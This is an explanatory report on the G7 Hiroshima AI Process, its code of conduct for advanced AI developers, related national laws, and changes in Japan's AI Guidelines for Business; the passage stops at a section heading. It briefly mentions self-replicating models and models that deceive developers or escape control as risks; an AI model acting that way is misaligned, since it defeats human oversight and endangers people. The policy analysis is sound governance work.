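# What national rules and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process ask of frontier AI developers

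## The Hiroshima AI Process and the developers it addresses

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, on governing the most advanced artificial intelligence systems. The G7's leaders began it in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, Japan. By the end of that year, their governments had agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for the organisations that develop such systems. Governments inside and outside the G7 have since made their own rules on the same matters, including safety testing, model security and incident reporting. These rules are law in the European Union, South Korea and several American states, and guidance without penalties in Japan. A company that trains a leading model and sells it worldwide has to deal with all of these rules.

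### Why neither the G7 nor the OECD can bind a company

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, as it did when the G7 (2026) foreign ministers met in Paris in November. The presidency rotates each year; Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The group has no founding treaty, parliament, court or permanent staff. Texts published by its leaders or ministers state what their governments agree on, and nobody can fine a company for departing from them. A company has a legal duty only when a legislature with power over it enacts one.

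The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a more formal body, with a founding treaty, a few dozen member states and a permanent staff in Paris. It mostly produces research, statistics and policy standards. Even its binding decisions oblige only states, not firms. Its main text on AI, the OECD AI Principles, is a non-binding recommendation that its members adopted in 2019. It favours AI that respects human rights, is transparent and robust, and has somebody accountable for it. The OECD supplies expertise and administration for the Hiroshima Process. It wrote a report that fed into the G7's discussions, and it runs the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that organisations use to describe publicly how they apply the code of conduct.

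### From the summit to the policy framework

The G7 leaders adopted the Process on 20 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Their digital ministers then did most of the work. At an online meeting on 7 September, the ministers focused on foundation models and generative AI and welcomed the OECD's report on the subject (G7, 2023). In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), published on 30 October, the leaders welcomed two finished texts for developers, a set of principles and a code of conduct.

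In a statement on 1 December, the G7 (2023) ministers completed the package by endorsing a Comprehensive Policy Framework with four parts: the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects, such as a competition for ways to counter disinformation. The guiding principles consist of two documents with almost the same name, and the code of conduct is a longer version of one of them, so people often confuse the three.

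| Text | Date | Whom it addresses | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems | 30 October 2023 | Organisations "developing and using" the most advanced systems | Eleven principles, each with a short explanation |
| Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems | 30 October 2023 | Organisations developing the most advanced systems | The same eleven points as actions, in more detail |
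| Guiding Principles for All AI Actors | 1 December 2023 | Everyone from developers to users | The eleven principles without the explanations, and a twelfth |

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the governments describe their list as a living document that builds on the OECD AI Principles in response to recent developments in advanced AI. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI* builds on the Guiding Principles and repeats their headings almost word for word, but gives more practical detail. On security, for instance, the principles give a few examples of what a developer might protect, while the Code adds a cybersecurity risk assessment, a process for managing vulnerabilities and a programme to detect insider threats.

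The December text instead covers a wider group of actors. The October principles, whose title mentioned only developers, already contained a line extending them to all AI actors where applicable. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* expands that line into a separate document, with the caveat that only developers can carry out some elements. Its twelfth principle, on responsible use, is that actors should improve their own and others' digital literacy and share information about new risks. The ministers "encourage" everyone to follow the Guiding Principles, but they "call on" developers to commit to the Code of Conduct. A hospital that uses a chatbot therefore falls under only the first request, while the company that trained the chatbot's model falls under both if the model is advanced enough.

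### What counts as an advanced AI system

That proviso is hard to apply because the G7's definition is close to circular. It defines "advanced AI systems" as the most advanced systems, including the leading foundation models and generative systems. The G7's earlier *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, from October 2023, was broader. It covered advanced AI systems "such as foundation models and generative AI", which could include a modest model as well as a leading one. The final wording covers only the most advanced systems but sets no numerical threshold for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model), revenue, users or test scores.

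Several later laws do use such figures, and a company can calculate whether it meets them. Under the G7 wording, each company decides for itself whether it is covered. This does little harm in a voluntary text, and the definition keeps up with the technology, whereas a fixed number becomes outdated. A law needs a clearer definition because a court has to know who owed the duty. Any country that wants to turn the G7's requests into obligations therefore has to specify which developers they cover.

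Three related terms recur in national rules. *Generative* AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code. EU law uses the term *general-purpose* for models that can do many different tasks. These are roughly what engineers call foundation models, meaning large models, trained on broad data, that others can adapt. *Frontier* models are the most capable of their time. A small image generator is therefore generative but not frontier, while a model that predicts the shapes of proteins may lead its field without being general-purpose.

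The 2023 texts use the similar phrase "most advanced" instead of "frontier", a word the G7 has since adopted. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the digital ministers' online meeting on 20 October 2026 ended with a chair's statement on "frontier AI models". The statement covered cybersecurity problems, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

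### Developers, providers and users

A developer trains a model or builds an AI system, a provider offers the system to others as a product or service, and a user uses it. One company can fill all three roles. The G7's text for all actors covers design, development, deployment, provision and use, but the governments did not define the actors who carry out these activities, and the terms have different meanings in different legal systems. In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. In Japan's guidelines, the provider is typically a firm, separate from the developer, that builds an AI system into a service.

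The missing definitions make it unclear how the G7's requests apply to three kinds of company. The first fine-tunes another firm's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as legal documents. The G7 does not specify how much training, or how large a change to the model, counts as "developing". If the resulting system is among the most capable, the wording seems to cover the company. The company can test its own version and publish the limits it finds, but it cannot document the original training data, which it may never have seen, or protect a copy of the model on the original developer's servers. Since the G7 wants actors to apply the principles according to their role, the safest reading is that such a company should follow the principles that fit its work. It has to decide for itself whether to commit to the Code as well.

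Neither October text exempts developers who release open weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it. The Code's requests for testing before deployment and for a public report with each significant release are easy to apply to such a release. Its security provisions aim to prevent "unsanctioned release" and to limit access to "unreleased model weights", so they protect the weights until the developer decides to publish them and do not forbid publication. Monitoring for misuse afterwards is much harder, because the copies run on other people's machines. In December 2023 the G7 ministers added that users of open-sourced advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant principles, which gives those users part of the responsibility but does not explain how users and developers should divide it. The subject was still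 unsettled in May, when the G7 (2026) digital ministers wrote that it would help to distinguish "between different degrees of openness".

The Code applies in part to a company's best model even if the company keeps it in-house for its own research or programming. Developers should take the Code's actions at every stage of a system's life, from design to use, and the passage on unreleased weights only makes sense for models that the public does not have. But the public report is for "new significant releases", which excludes a model that stays inside the company. Whether the developer should test such a model before using it depends on whether internal use counts as deployment. The G7 does not define the word, but its text refers to "deployment including placement on the market", which makes a market launch only one form of deployment. On that reading, a developer should test a powerful model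 before its own staff rely on it, though outsiders might never learn of the model or the results.

### Four ways to make a domestic rule

The governments left such gaps for national rules to fill. Both October texts state that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing them. Both also call on organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so the G7 meant the texts to serve in the interim rather than replace legislation.

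Some domestic rules carry penalties and some do not, and either kind may or may not refer to an international text. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business refer to the G7 texts and carry no penalty. Other governments have written their own voluntary codes on the same subjects, including Canada, which published one for generative AI in September 2023, a month before the G7 finished its texts. South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding and does not rely on an international text, setting its own definitions, duties and fines. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are also binding, but both refer to international work. The AI Act provides for codes of practice that take international approaches into account, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they build international standards into their published safety frameworks.

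A law can give legal weight to an outside document by referring to it. But a law's reference to "international standards" does not show that the Code of Conduct has become law, because the term usually means technical documents from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and the Code is a political text. A developer that follows the Code will have done much of what a statute requires, but still has to check the statute.

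The freedom the G7 gave its members probably made agreement possible, since the EU was then negotiating a binding act and Japan preferred guidance. It also means that a country can do nothing and still be consistent with the texts. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that supports the Process, has objected to this freedom. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, quoted on its page *Hiroshima AI Process*, CAIDP welcomed the companies' first reports but argued that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the leaders to write the principles into enforceable law. The G7 has not done so. 春夏冬 reports that in October 2026 G7 ministers discussed how their approaches were converging and considered a high-level group to coordinate them, but did not decide to set one up.

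### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has worked to spread the texts beyond the G7. In May 2024 its prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary framework for governments that support the Process. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* puts the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. By October 2025 the group had 57 countries and one region, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). The ministry's list for August 2026, which 春夏冬 cites, has 69 countries and the European Union. The members hold very different views on regulation. In May 2025 they included the United States, South Korea, India, Kenya, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, but not China, according to the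 ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* page.

The Partners' Community is the counterpart for companies, international organisations and other bodies. It began in February 2025 with 16 members and had 52 by October 2026. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme, which do not train frontier models. It aims to help the governments understand and apply the Process and to encourage developers to report on their practices.

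Representatives of 34 Friends Group members and 32 partner organisations met in Tokyo in March 2026, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan of voluntary workshops, training courses and information exchanges for the following year. In one project, the ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator and a South Korean preparatory school are leading a study of how the Process fits with other governance frameworks. Anthropic pointed to its published safety policy and its report under the Reporting Framework. Governments can join without committing to legislate, and companies can become partners without filing a report.

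## The eleven actions in the G7 code of conduct

The eight-page Code of Conduct lists eleven actions, each with a heading in the imperative and a few paragraphs on how a developer might carry it out. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry reprint the actions in English in Part 3 of their *AI Guidelines for Business*, version 1.2 (2026).

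In July 2023 seven American companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments, which the White House set out in *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three months later the G7 reused many of the same phrases in its code of conduct. Inflection, a start-up that had made the commitments, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* because it would extend the commitments beyond the United States. The G7 governments added some demands and softened others.

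### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Action 1 covers a system's whole life, but most of its detail concerns testing. A developer should have both its own staff and independent outsiders test the model by several methods, including red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do harm. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several checkpoints, in particular before deployment. The developer should then reduce the risks found, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests. It should also keep technical documentation up to date and "seek to enable traceability" of its datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can later work out how a fault arose.

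The G7 names seven groups of risk for developers to consider when they design these tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that makes it easier to develop, acquire or use weapons, including for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software
- risks to health and safety, including from a system that uses tools, controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
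- models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models
- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- the risk that one event starts a chain reaction that harms "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

Much of this list follows the White House document. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions. Chain reactions are hard to test for because the G7 does not name any kind of event that could start one. A developer could perhaps study what would happen if a model that many hospitals or banks relied on failed everywhere at once. The list has no general entry for models that deceive their developers or escape their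 control, although it does include self-replication, which is one way a model could escape.

Developers "commit to devote attention" to the seven groups "as appropriate", which is a modest promise. The G7 does not specify how many tests are enough, who counts as independent or what result is bad enough to delay a release. Companies have set their own standards for the last of these. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises reports from 20 organisations, and those with highly capable models described capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards.

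Under action 2, a developer would monitor its systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and take "appropriate action" on what it finds. The G7 also encourages developers "to consider, for example, facilitating" reports of problems by outsiders. This is softer than the American text, in which the seven companies committed to offering bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses, or to including AI in their existing bounty programmes. The G7 also only encourages developers to keep records of reported incidents, though a developer without records would struggle to spot the patterns of misuse mentioned in the heading of action 2.

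### Reports, shared information and published policies

Action 3 is the most concrete of the eleven. A developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release of an advanced system and keep it up to date. The G7 suggests four kinds of content:

- details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks
- the model's capacities, and any limits on its performance that affect where people should use it
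- an assessment of its effects and risks, such as bias and threats to privacy
- the results of red-teaming to establish whether the model was fit to leave development

The report should be clear enough for customers and users to interpret the model's output. Many companies already publish a similar document, called a model card or system card. The OECD found, however, that firms selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, which may inform the customer but do not meet a request to report publicly.

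*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such a report would reveal by comparing six government policies with a list of 100 facts that a developer could disclose about a model. The Code covers 12 of these facts, compared with seven for the White House commitments and 30 for the EU's AI Act as negotiated at the time. Seven of the 12 are about the model itself and five are about its later use. None are about the data, labour or computing power used to build it, so a developer could follow action 3 closely without revealing what it had trained the model on. The paper also finds that governments generally did not specify how precise the figures should be or how to report an evaluation, so two developers could test for the same danger and publish results that cannot be compared.

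Under Action 4, developers should share information with each other, governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also join or set up bodies that work on shared standards and best practices. They share with public authorities "as appropriate", and the G7 names no authority, sets no deadline and does not define an incident. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) therefore overstates the Code's terms when it lists the Code among several voluntary frameworks that "require" signatories to share information on dangerous capabilities. The sharing should also protect intellectual property, which gives companies a reason to withhold details.

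Under action 5, a developer should write, publish and regularly update policies on how it governs AI and manages risk, and train its staff to follow them. The policies should explain who is accountable and how the company identifies, assesses and prevents risks. The developer should also disclose, "where appropriate", its privacy policies, including those for users' prompts and the system's outputs. A safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, would cover much of this. But the G7 does not ask developers to include a threshold in the policy or to state any conditions under which they would stop training or cancel a release.

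### Protecting the weights and marking the output

Action 6 covers physical security, cybersecurity and insider threats, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it and can then remove its safeguards. A developer would keep the weights in a secure environment, limit how many people can access them, look for and fix vulnerabilities, and review its defences regularly. It would also run a programme to detect insiders who might leak or steal the weights.

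The G7 wants that programme to be consistent with the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. The standard is practical because most companies already have such protection. But it varies with the company, so a firm that is careless with its trade secrets could be equally careless with its weights. The G7 also does not specify which attackers the defences should withstand, and keeping out a foreign intelligence service costs far more than keeping out an ordinary criminal.

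Action 7 is about helping people recognise AI-generated content through means such as provenance data (information about where a file came from) and watermarks (signals in the content that software can detect). The provenance data should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let anyone check whether content came from their system. The White House commitment covered only sound and images, while the G7 code refers to "content" in general, which includes text.

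The qualifier "where technically feasible" matters most for text, because a short passage has little room for a hidden signal and rewording can remove it. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools but adoption remained limited. Most organisations instead told users about AI through their policies and product design. The G7 encourages such notices as an additional measure.

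### Research, social priorities, standards and data

The remaining four actions give outsiders less to check. Action 8 is to prioritize research on safety, security and social risks and to invest in tools that reduce them. The topics include child protection and disinformation, and the risks to manage include effects on the climate, but the G7 does not suggest how much to spend. Action 9 is to prioritize systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, health and education, and to support digital literacy. Action 10 is to help develop international technical standards and to use them where appropriate. Action 11 concerns the quality of training data and the protection of personal data and intellectual property, including copyright.

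In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells doubted that actions 8 and 9 belonged in a regulatory text. Most developers of generative AI would find it hard to show that they had prioritized the great challenges, unless it were enough to say that a general-purpose model might help with anything. Sanchez-Graells also objected that action 11 should have started from compliance with the law. Privacy and copyright law already bind developers, yet the G7 encourages them to take "appropriate" safeguards and adds in the final sentence that they "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks".

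### What the verbs and qualifiers mean

The demands fall into three groups by their wording.

| Wording | Main demands |
|---|---|
| "commit to" | Give attention to the listed risks and work with others to reduce them (1); fund safety research and tools (8). Action 6 includes "a commitment" to manage vulnerabilities and review security |
| "should" | Test securely and keep documentation (1); monitor after release (2); publish transparency reports (3); share information (4); set risk policies (5); store weights securely (6); try to build detection tools (7); support digital literacy (9); obey the law (11) |
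| "are encouraged to" | Consider bounties and keep incident records (2); label AI systems (7); share research (8); work on standards (10); manage data quality and protect privacy and copyright (11) |

The Code's strongest-looking verb is "commit", but it does not record a promise by any particular company. In the White House document, the verb recorded what named companies had promised, whereas the G7 governments wrote the Code themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies have not signed on to the Code as they did to some national commitments. Some have endorsed it publicly. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) quotes a statement from Anthropic that the Code "will inform our development and deployment practices". Anthropic expresses support there but does not promise to carry out all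 eleven actions.

The verbs probably reflect how the governments assembled the text more than any ranking of the demands. A developer "commits" to devote attention to dangerous capabilities, which takes little work, but only "should" publish a full report on each major model, which takes months of testing. The Code uses "must" only once, to say that states must meet their obligations under human rights law.

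The qualifiers matter more in practice. "As appropriate", "where appropriate" and close variants occur about fifteen times, and they let the company decide whether to act. Without a standard for what is appropriate, an outsider has little basis for disputing the decision. "Where technically feasible" is narrower, because engineers can test a company's claim that a watermark would not work. Elsewhere, "appropriate" affects only how much a company does. Under action 6, for example, the security of the model weights should suit the risks, but the company cannot decide that they need none. The central request in action 3, a report containing "meaningful information" for each significant release, is not qualified by "where appropriate".

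### Uses the G7 calls unacceptable

Before listing the eleven actions, the G7 says that organisations should not build or release advanced AI in a way that weakens democratic values, is particularly harmful to people or communities, helps terrorists, promotes criminal misuse or creates "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights. It calls such conduct "not acceptable", which is the closest the code comes to a prohibition.

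The passage applies to development as well as deployment, so in principle a company could violate it before releasing anything. But the G7 does not explain when harm is "particularly" great or a risk "substantial", and it does not assign anyone to decide. In the Guiding Principles' version of the list, as Sanchez-Graells quotes it, organisations should not "enable criminal misuse", whereas in the Code they should not "promote" it. The G7 has not explained this change, which makes the Code easier to satisfy because almost any capable model enables some crime but very few companies promote it.

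### A model that could help with cyberattacks

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and tests show that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Offensive cyber capability is on the list in action 1, so the developer should already have tested for it in a secure environment, using both its own testers and independent ones. It should now reduce the risk, for example by training the model to refuse requests for attacks, offering the strongest features only to vetted security firms, or giving software makers time to fix their products before the release. The Code does not prescribe any of these measures. It also does not require the developer to test again afterwards to see whether the measures worked, although its reference to testing at "several checkpoints" suggests that the developer should.

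The G7 also notes that cyber capabilities can have defensive uses and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A worrying test result alone therefore does not rule out a release. The developer has to weigh how much the model helps defenders against how much it helps attackers, and the G7 offers no method for doing so.

The company alone decides whether the remaining risk is too high. It also judges whether the risk to security is "substantial", which is when the passage on unacceptable uses applies. The company's own policy under action 5 may be stricter. The OECD notes that Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic have published safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. Such a framework gives the developer a rule for stopping, but the developer wrote that rule and can change it. Without a framework, a developer can release the model and still maintain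 that it took "appropriate measures".

If the developer goes ahead, it should publish the red-teaming results in its transparency report, but too much detail could teach criminals what to ask the model for. The White House commitments let companies leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. Action 3 contains no such exception, but the G7 introduces the contents of the report with "for example", so a developer can omit the details and publish a summary. It could give the full results to a government under action 4, if it considers that appropriate. It should also guard the weights, since a stolen copy would work without the restrictions on the public version.

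Suppose criminals then use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The developer should have been monitoring for misuse and should take appropriate action, which could mean closing accounts, tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The G7 does not say how serious an attack must be before the developer should withdraw the model. The developer should share information about the incident, but it has no deadline for doing so and no duty to inform the hospital.

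### Whether a company can breach the Code

Critics object that the code sets no thresholds, deadlines or stopping rule, so nobody can break it. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson called the eleven points "too vague" for developers to implement without further detail in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Sanchez-Graells pointed out that the G7 wants measures to match the risks but provides no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels.

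The hospital example supports the objection for the most important decision, whether to release a dangerous model. The objection is weaker elsewhere. A company that launches its best model without any public report, or lets every employee copy the weights, is clearly not following the Code, and outsiders could criticise it for that, though nobody could fine it. Christodorescu and colleagues also considered the text more specific than many other sets of AI principles about who is responsible and what they should do.

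Defenders of the Code can reply that the G7 meant it as a stopgap and left such decisions to later national rules. A common base for those rules has to be general enough for countries with different legal systems to accept. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) also presents the Process as a route towards a common framework.

There is good evidence that legislators used the text this way. Members of the European Parliament told Allen and Adamson that the Code had directly inspired some sections of the AI Act. The clearest trace is in the European Commission's page *Recital 110*, which contains one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles. The passage lists risks that it attributes to "international approaches", and its list repeats the one in action 1 almost word for word, including a mistake. The White House had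 written of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 dropped the comma after "design", and the EU's version has the same meaningless "design acquisition".

But a shared list of risks is a weak basis for common rules. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties, so the EU still had to set out the obligations, and the threshold for the strictest of them, in the articles. Sanchez-Graells found it striking that the EU and the United Kingdom both endorsed the G7's principles in 2023, when the EU was completing a detailed law and the UK wanted hardly any regulation. If the principles are compatible with both policies, they do little to bring the two closer together.

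Allen and Adamson, whose work received funding from the Japanese government, wanted the G7 to close this gap itself. They proposed turning the actions into tasks that could be monitored and enforced, with enough detail for the EU to presume that a developer following the Code also met the Act's codes of practice. The G7 has instead focused on reporting. In May the OECD (2026) launched a new version of the Reporting Framework, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. The actions were unchanged from October 2023 when Japan's ministries reprinted them in March 2026, and they still had no threshold or deadline.

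## Guidance that refers to the G7 texts: Japan's AI Guidelines for Business

A government that wants companies to follow the Code of Conduct can refer to it in a domestic document instead of writing its own version. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. Governments often regulate building this way, telling builders to follow a named technical standard that specifies the measurements.

The effect of referring to an outside text depends on the force of the domestic document and on the verb that links the two. An outside text becomes law for companies if a statute requires them to comply with it, but not if guidance only recommends reading it. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are the clearest example of such a reference for advanced AI, because they name the G7 texts, reprint them and specify who should follow them. The Guidelines carry no penalties, so the verb, which the Japanese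 government changed in March 2026, matters a great deal.

### Origins and coverage

Japan's communications ministry and its economy ministry issued the first version of the guidelines in April 2024. It replaced draft guidelines on AI research and development, guidelines on using AI, and a guide to AI governance. Version 1.1 followed in March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The ministries call the text a living document and plan to keep revising it. According to their summary slides, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), they consulted the public and about 100 experts from companies, universities, and civic and consumer groups.

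In the preface, the ministries explain that they chose soft law because Japan hopes AI will make up for its shrinking workforce, legislation lags behind the technology, and detailed legal duties might hold back innovation. But they warn that a company could lose business if society judges its precautions inadequate.

The guidelines cover every company and public body that develops, provides or uses AI in its work, from spam filters to frontier models. They do not cover people who use AI privately, or the firms and individuals who supply data. The business that obtains the data is responsible for it. The ministries want each business to match its precautions to the severity and likelihood of harm, and they accept that a small firm has limited resources.

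### Why, what and how

In the main text of the guidelines, the ministries explain why a business should take care with AI and what it should do. In a separate appendix, they suggest how to do it.

The "why" consists of three values from a 2019 government statement, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The "what" begins with ten common principles for all businesses. Seven concern a company's own conduct:

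1. putting people first
2. safety
3. fairness
4. privacy
5. security
6. transparency
7. accountability

The remaining principles are education, fair competition and innovation, which the ministries expect companies to pursue together with the rest of society. The appendix shows companies how to put the guidelines into practice, with explanations of each item, checklists, worksheets and hypothetical cases.

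Part 3 of the main text adds items for developers, Part 4 for providers and Part 5 for business users. Each item's code combines the role and the number of the principle, so D-5) i is the first item for developers under principle 5, security. A dash in the ministries' table of items means that the role has no special item under that principle, but the company should still follow the common principle. For example, developers have no special item on putting people first, but they should not build systems meant to manipulate people's decisions or emotions.

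The ministries also describe a management cycle, which they call agile governance, for all three roles. A company analyses the risks, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, runs it and evaluates the results. It then repeats the cycle, because the technology and public expectations will have changed. The ministries want senior managers to lead this work and to treat its cost as an investment.

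### What every developer should do

The ministries consider developers' influence on a model's output especially strong, because developers can design and change the model directly. Part 3 contains twelve items for developers, grouped by stage of development. The ministries call eleven of them "important" and only "expect" effort on the twelfth, which is about innovation.

The first items concern *training data*. Under D-2) i, a developer should collect data properly and obey the law when the data include personal information or other people's intellectual property. It should also consider controls on who can access the data. The ministries repeat this item under privacy, where it is the only one for developers. The common principles add that companies should take care to keep pirated copies and other illegal material out of the training data.

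In the two items on *bias*, D-3) i and ii, the ministries acknowledge that nobody can remove it completely. A developer should train the model on representative data and check the system for unfair bias, which the ministries define as a disadvantage to particular people or groups that has no rational explanation. The developer should also consider users' prompts, information that the model looks up while answering, and connected outside services, since these can introduce bias even when the training data were sound.

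On *safety*, item D-2) ii covers performance in unexpected conditions and ways of limiting harm, such as guardrails in case a connected robot goes out of control. The provisional English translation opens the item with a sentence about setting a policy on safe use, which repeats the next item. The Japanese original, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), opens it with the aim of preventing harm to people's lives, bodies, property and minds and to the environment. The ministries warn on the translation's cover that readers should consult the original for accuracy.

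Item D-2) iii, on a policy for safe use, also applies to developers that build on an existing model. They should check the licence, the data behind the model and whether the model is authentic. This partly fills the gap that the G7 texts leave on fine-tuning. The ministries count further training of an existing model as part of the developer's role, and they add in a footnote that providers and business users who fine-tune or retrain a model should take the same care over safety as a developer. A company that fine-tunes another firm's model therefore has some responsibility for the result, but the ministries do not set out how the two firms should divide it.

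For *security*, a developer should build protection into the whole process (D-5) i) and keep up with new attack methods (D-5) ii). The ministries point developers to a separate guideline from March 2026 with examples of technical defences for systems that contain large language models.

Under item D-6) i, on *records*, a developer should keep records of its work so that it can investigate later, because a model may perform much better or worse once people start to use it. The common principles suggest logging the training process, the inputs and outputs, and the grounds for the system's decisions, as far as the volume of data allows. When deciding how long to keep the logs, a company should consider how useful they would be for finding the cause of an accident or proving who is liable for the damage.

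*Information for others* comes under D-6) ii and D-7) i. The developer should tell the people involved with the system about:

- its technical characteristics and safety mechanisms
- foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them
- the uses for which the developer intends it
- faults, their causes and what the developer is doing about them
- updates and the reasons for them
- how the developer collects training data

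The developer can pass this information on through the provider. It should also warn the provider directly that output quality may change, and explain what it has done about bias.

Finally, D-7) ii asks developers to document the development process, the collection and labelling of data, and the algorithms. As far as possible, the documents should be in a form that outsiders can verify. A note adds that developers do not have to disclose all of them, so outsiders may never see some of the documents written in that form. The ministries also accept that a company may protect its trade secrets and need not publish its source code.

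These items suit a firm that makes, for instance, software for spotting faulty parts in a factory. They are less adequate for a frontier developer, because none of the twelve specifically covers testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, testing by independent outsiders, or the theft of model weights. The ministries rely on the G7 texts for those matters.

### How the wording on advanced systems changed

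The guidelines use the G7's definition of an advanced AI system, so they too lack a numerical threshold. The G7's Guiding Principles for All AI Actors appear as Section D of Part 2, which is for all businesses. Its Code of Conduct appears in Part 3, after the twelve items for developers.

Version 1.0 already told developers of advanced systems to comply with the Code, and version 1.1 kept that wording. The ministries have published a marked-up translation showing the changes in version 1.2. A similar copy is available in Japanese.

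| | Version 1.1 (March 2025) | Version 1.2 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow the Guiding Principles | Businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Businesses involved in any AI system |
| Wording on the Guiding Principles | "should comply with" (遵守すべきである) | "should act in accordance with" (即した行動をすべきである) |
| Whom the passage on the Code addresses | Developers of advanced AI systems | Developers of advanced AI systems |
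| Wording on the Code | "should comply with" (遵守すべきである) | "are encouraged to refer to" (参照することが望ましい) |
| Text of the Code in the main document | A summary of what it adds to the principles | The whole Code |
| Reporting Framework | Developers that comply with the Code are expected to take part | The same |

The Japanese text contains the same change, which confirms that it did not arise in translation. The verb in version 1.1, 遵守, is the ordinary word for obeying a law, and the ministries use it in the same document for obeying legislation on personal information. The phrase that replaced it for the Code means "it is desirable to refer to", which a developer could do by reading the Code and then deciding not to follow it. The new phrase for the Guiding Principles, roughly "should act in line with", is a little looser than "comply" but still describes how a company should act.

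### Wider principles

Under version 1.1, a company that made only simple AI systems could ignore Section D, but under version 1.2 it should act in line with the Guiding Principles. This may add little in practice, because most of the principles are about advanced systems. The third, for example, is to report publicly on the capabilities and limits of "advanced AI systems", and a company that makes only a spam filter has none. The G7 also applies the principles only "when and as relevant and appropriate". The company could still follow the principles' general advice, such as managing risks throughout a system's life and protecting personal data, but the ten common principles already cover both.

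The ministries have not made the new scope entirely clear. One of their summary slides applies Section D to businesses involved in any AI system, as the guidelines do. Another, a chart of what the guidelines cover, places Section D under measures for advanced systems and separately lists the common principles as the measures for every kind of AI. The guidelines should take precedence over a slide, but a small company that read only the chart could reasonably conclude that Section D did not apply to it.

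The change also simplified the guidance for providers and business users. Under version 1.1, those that handled advanced systems were to comply with the first eleven principles to an appropriate extent, and with the twelfth, on responsible use, without that qualification. The ministries have replaced this with a single sentence asking all AI actors to act in line with Section D.

### The whole Code in the main text

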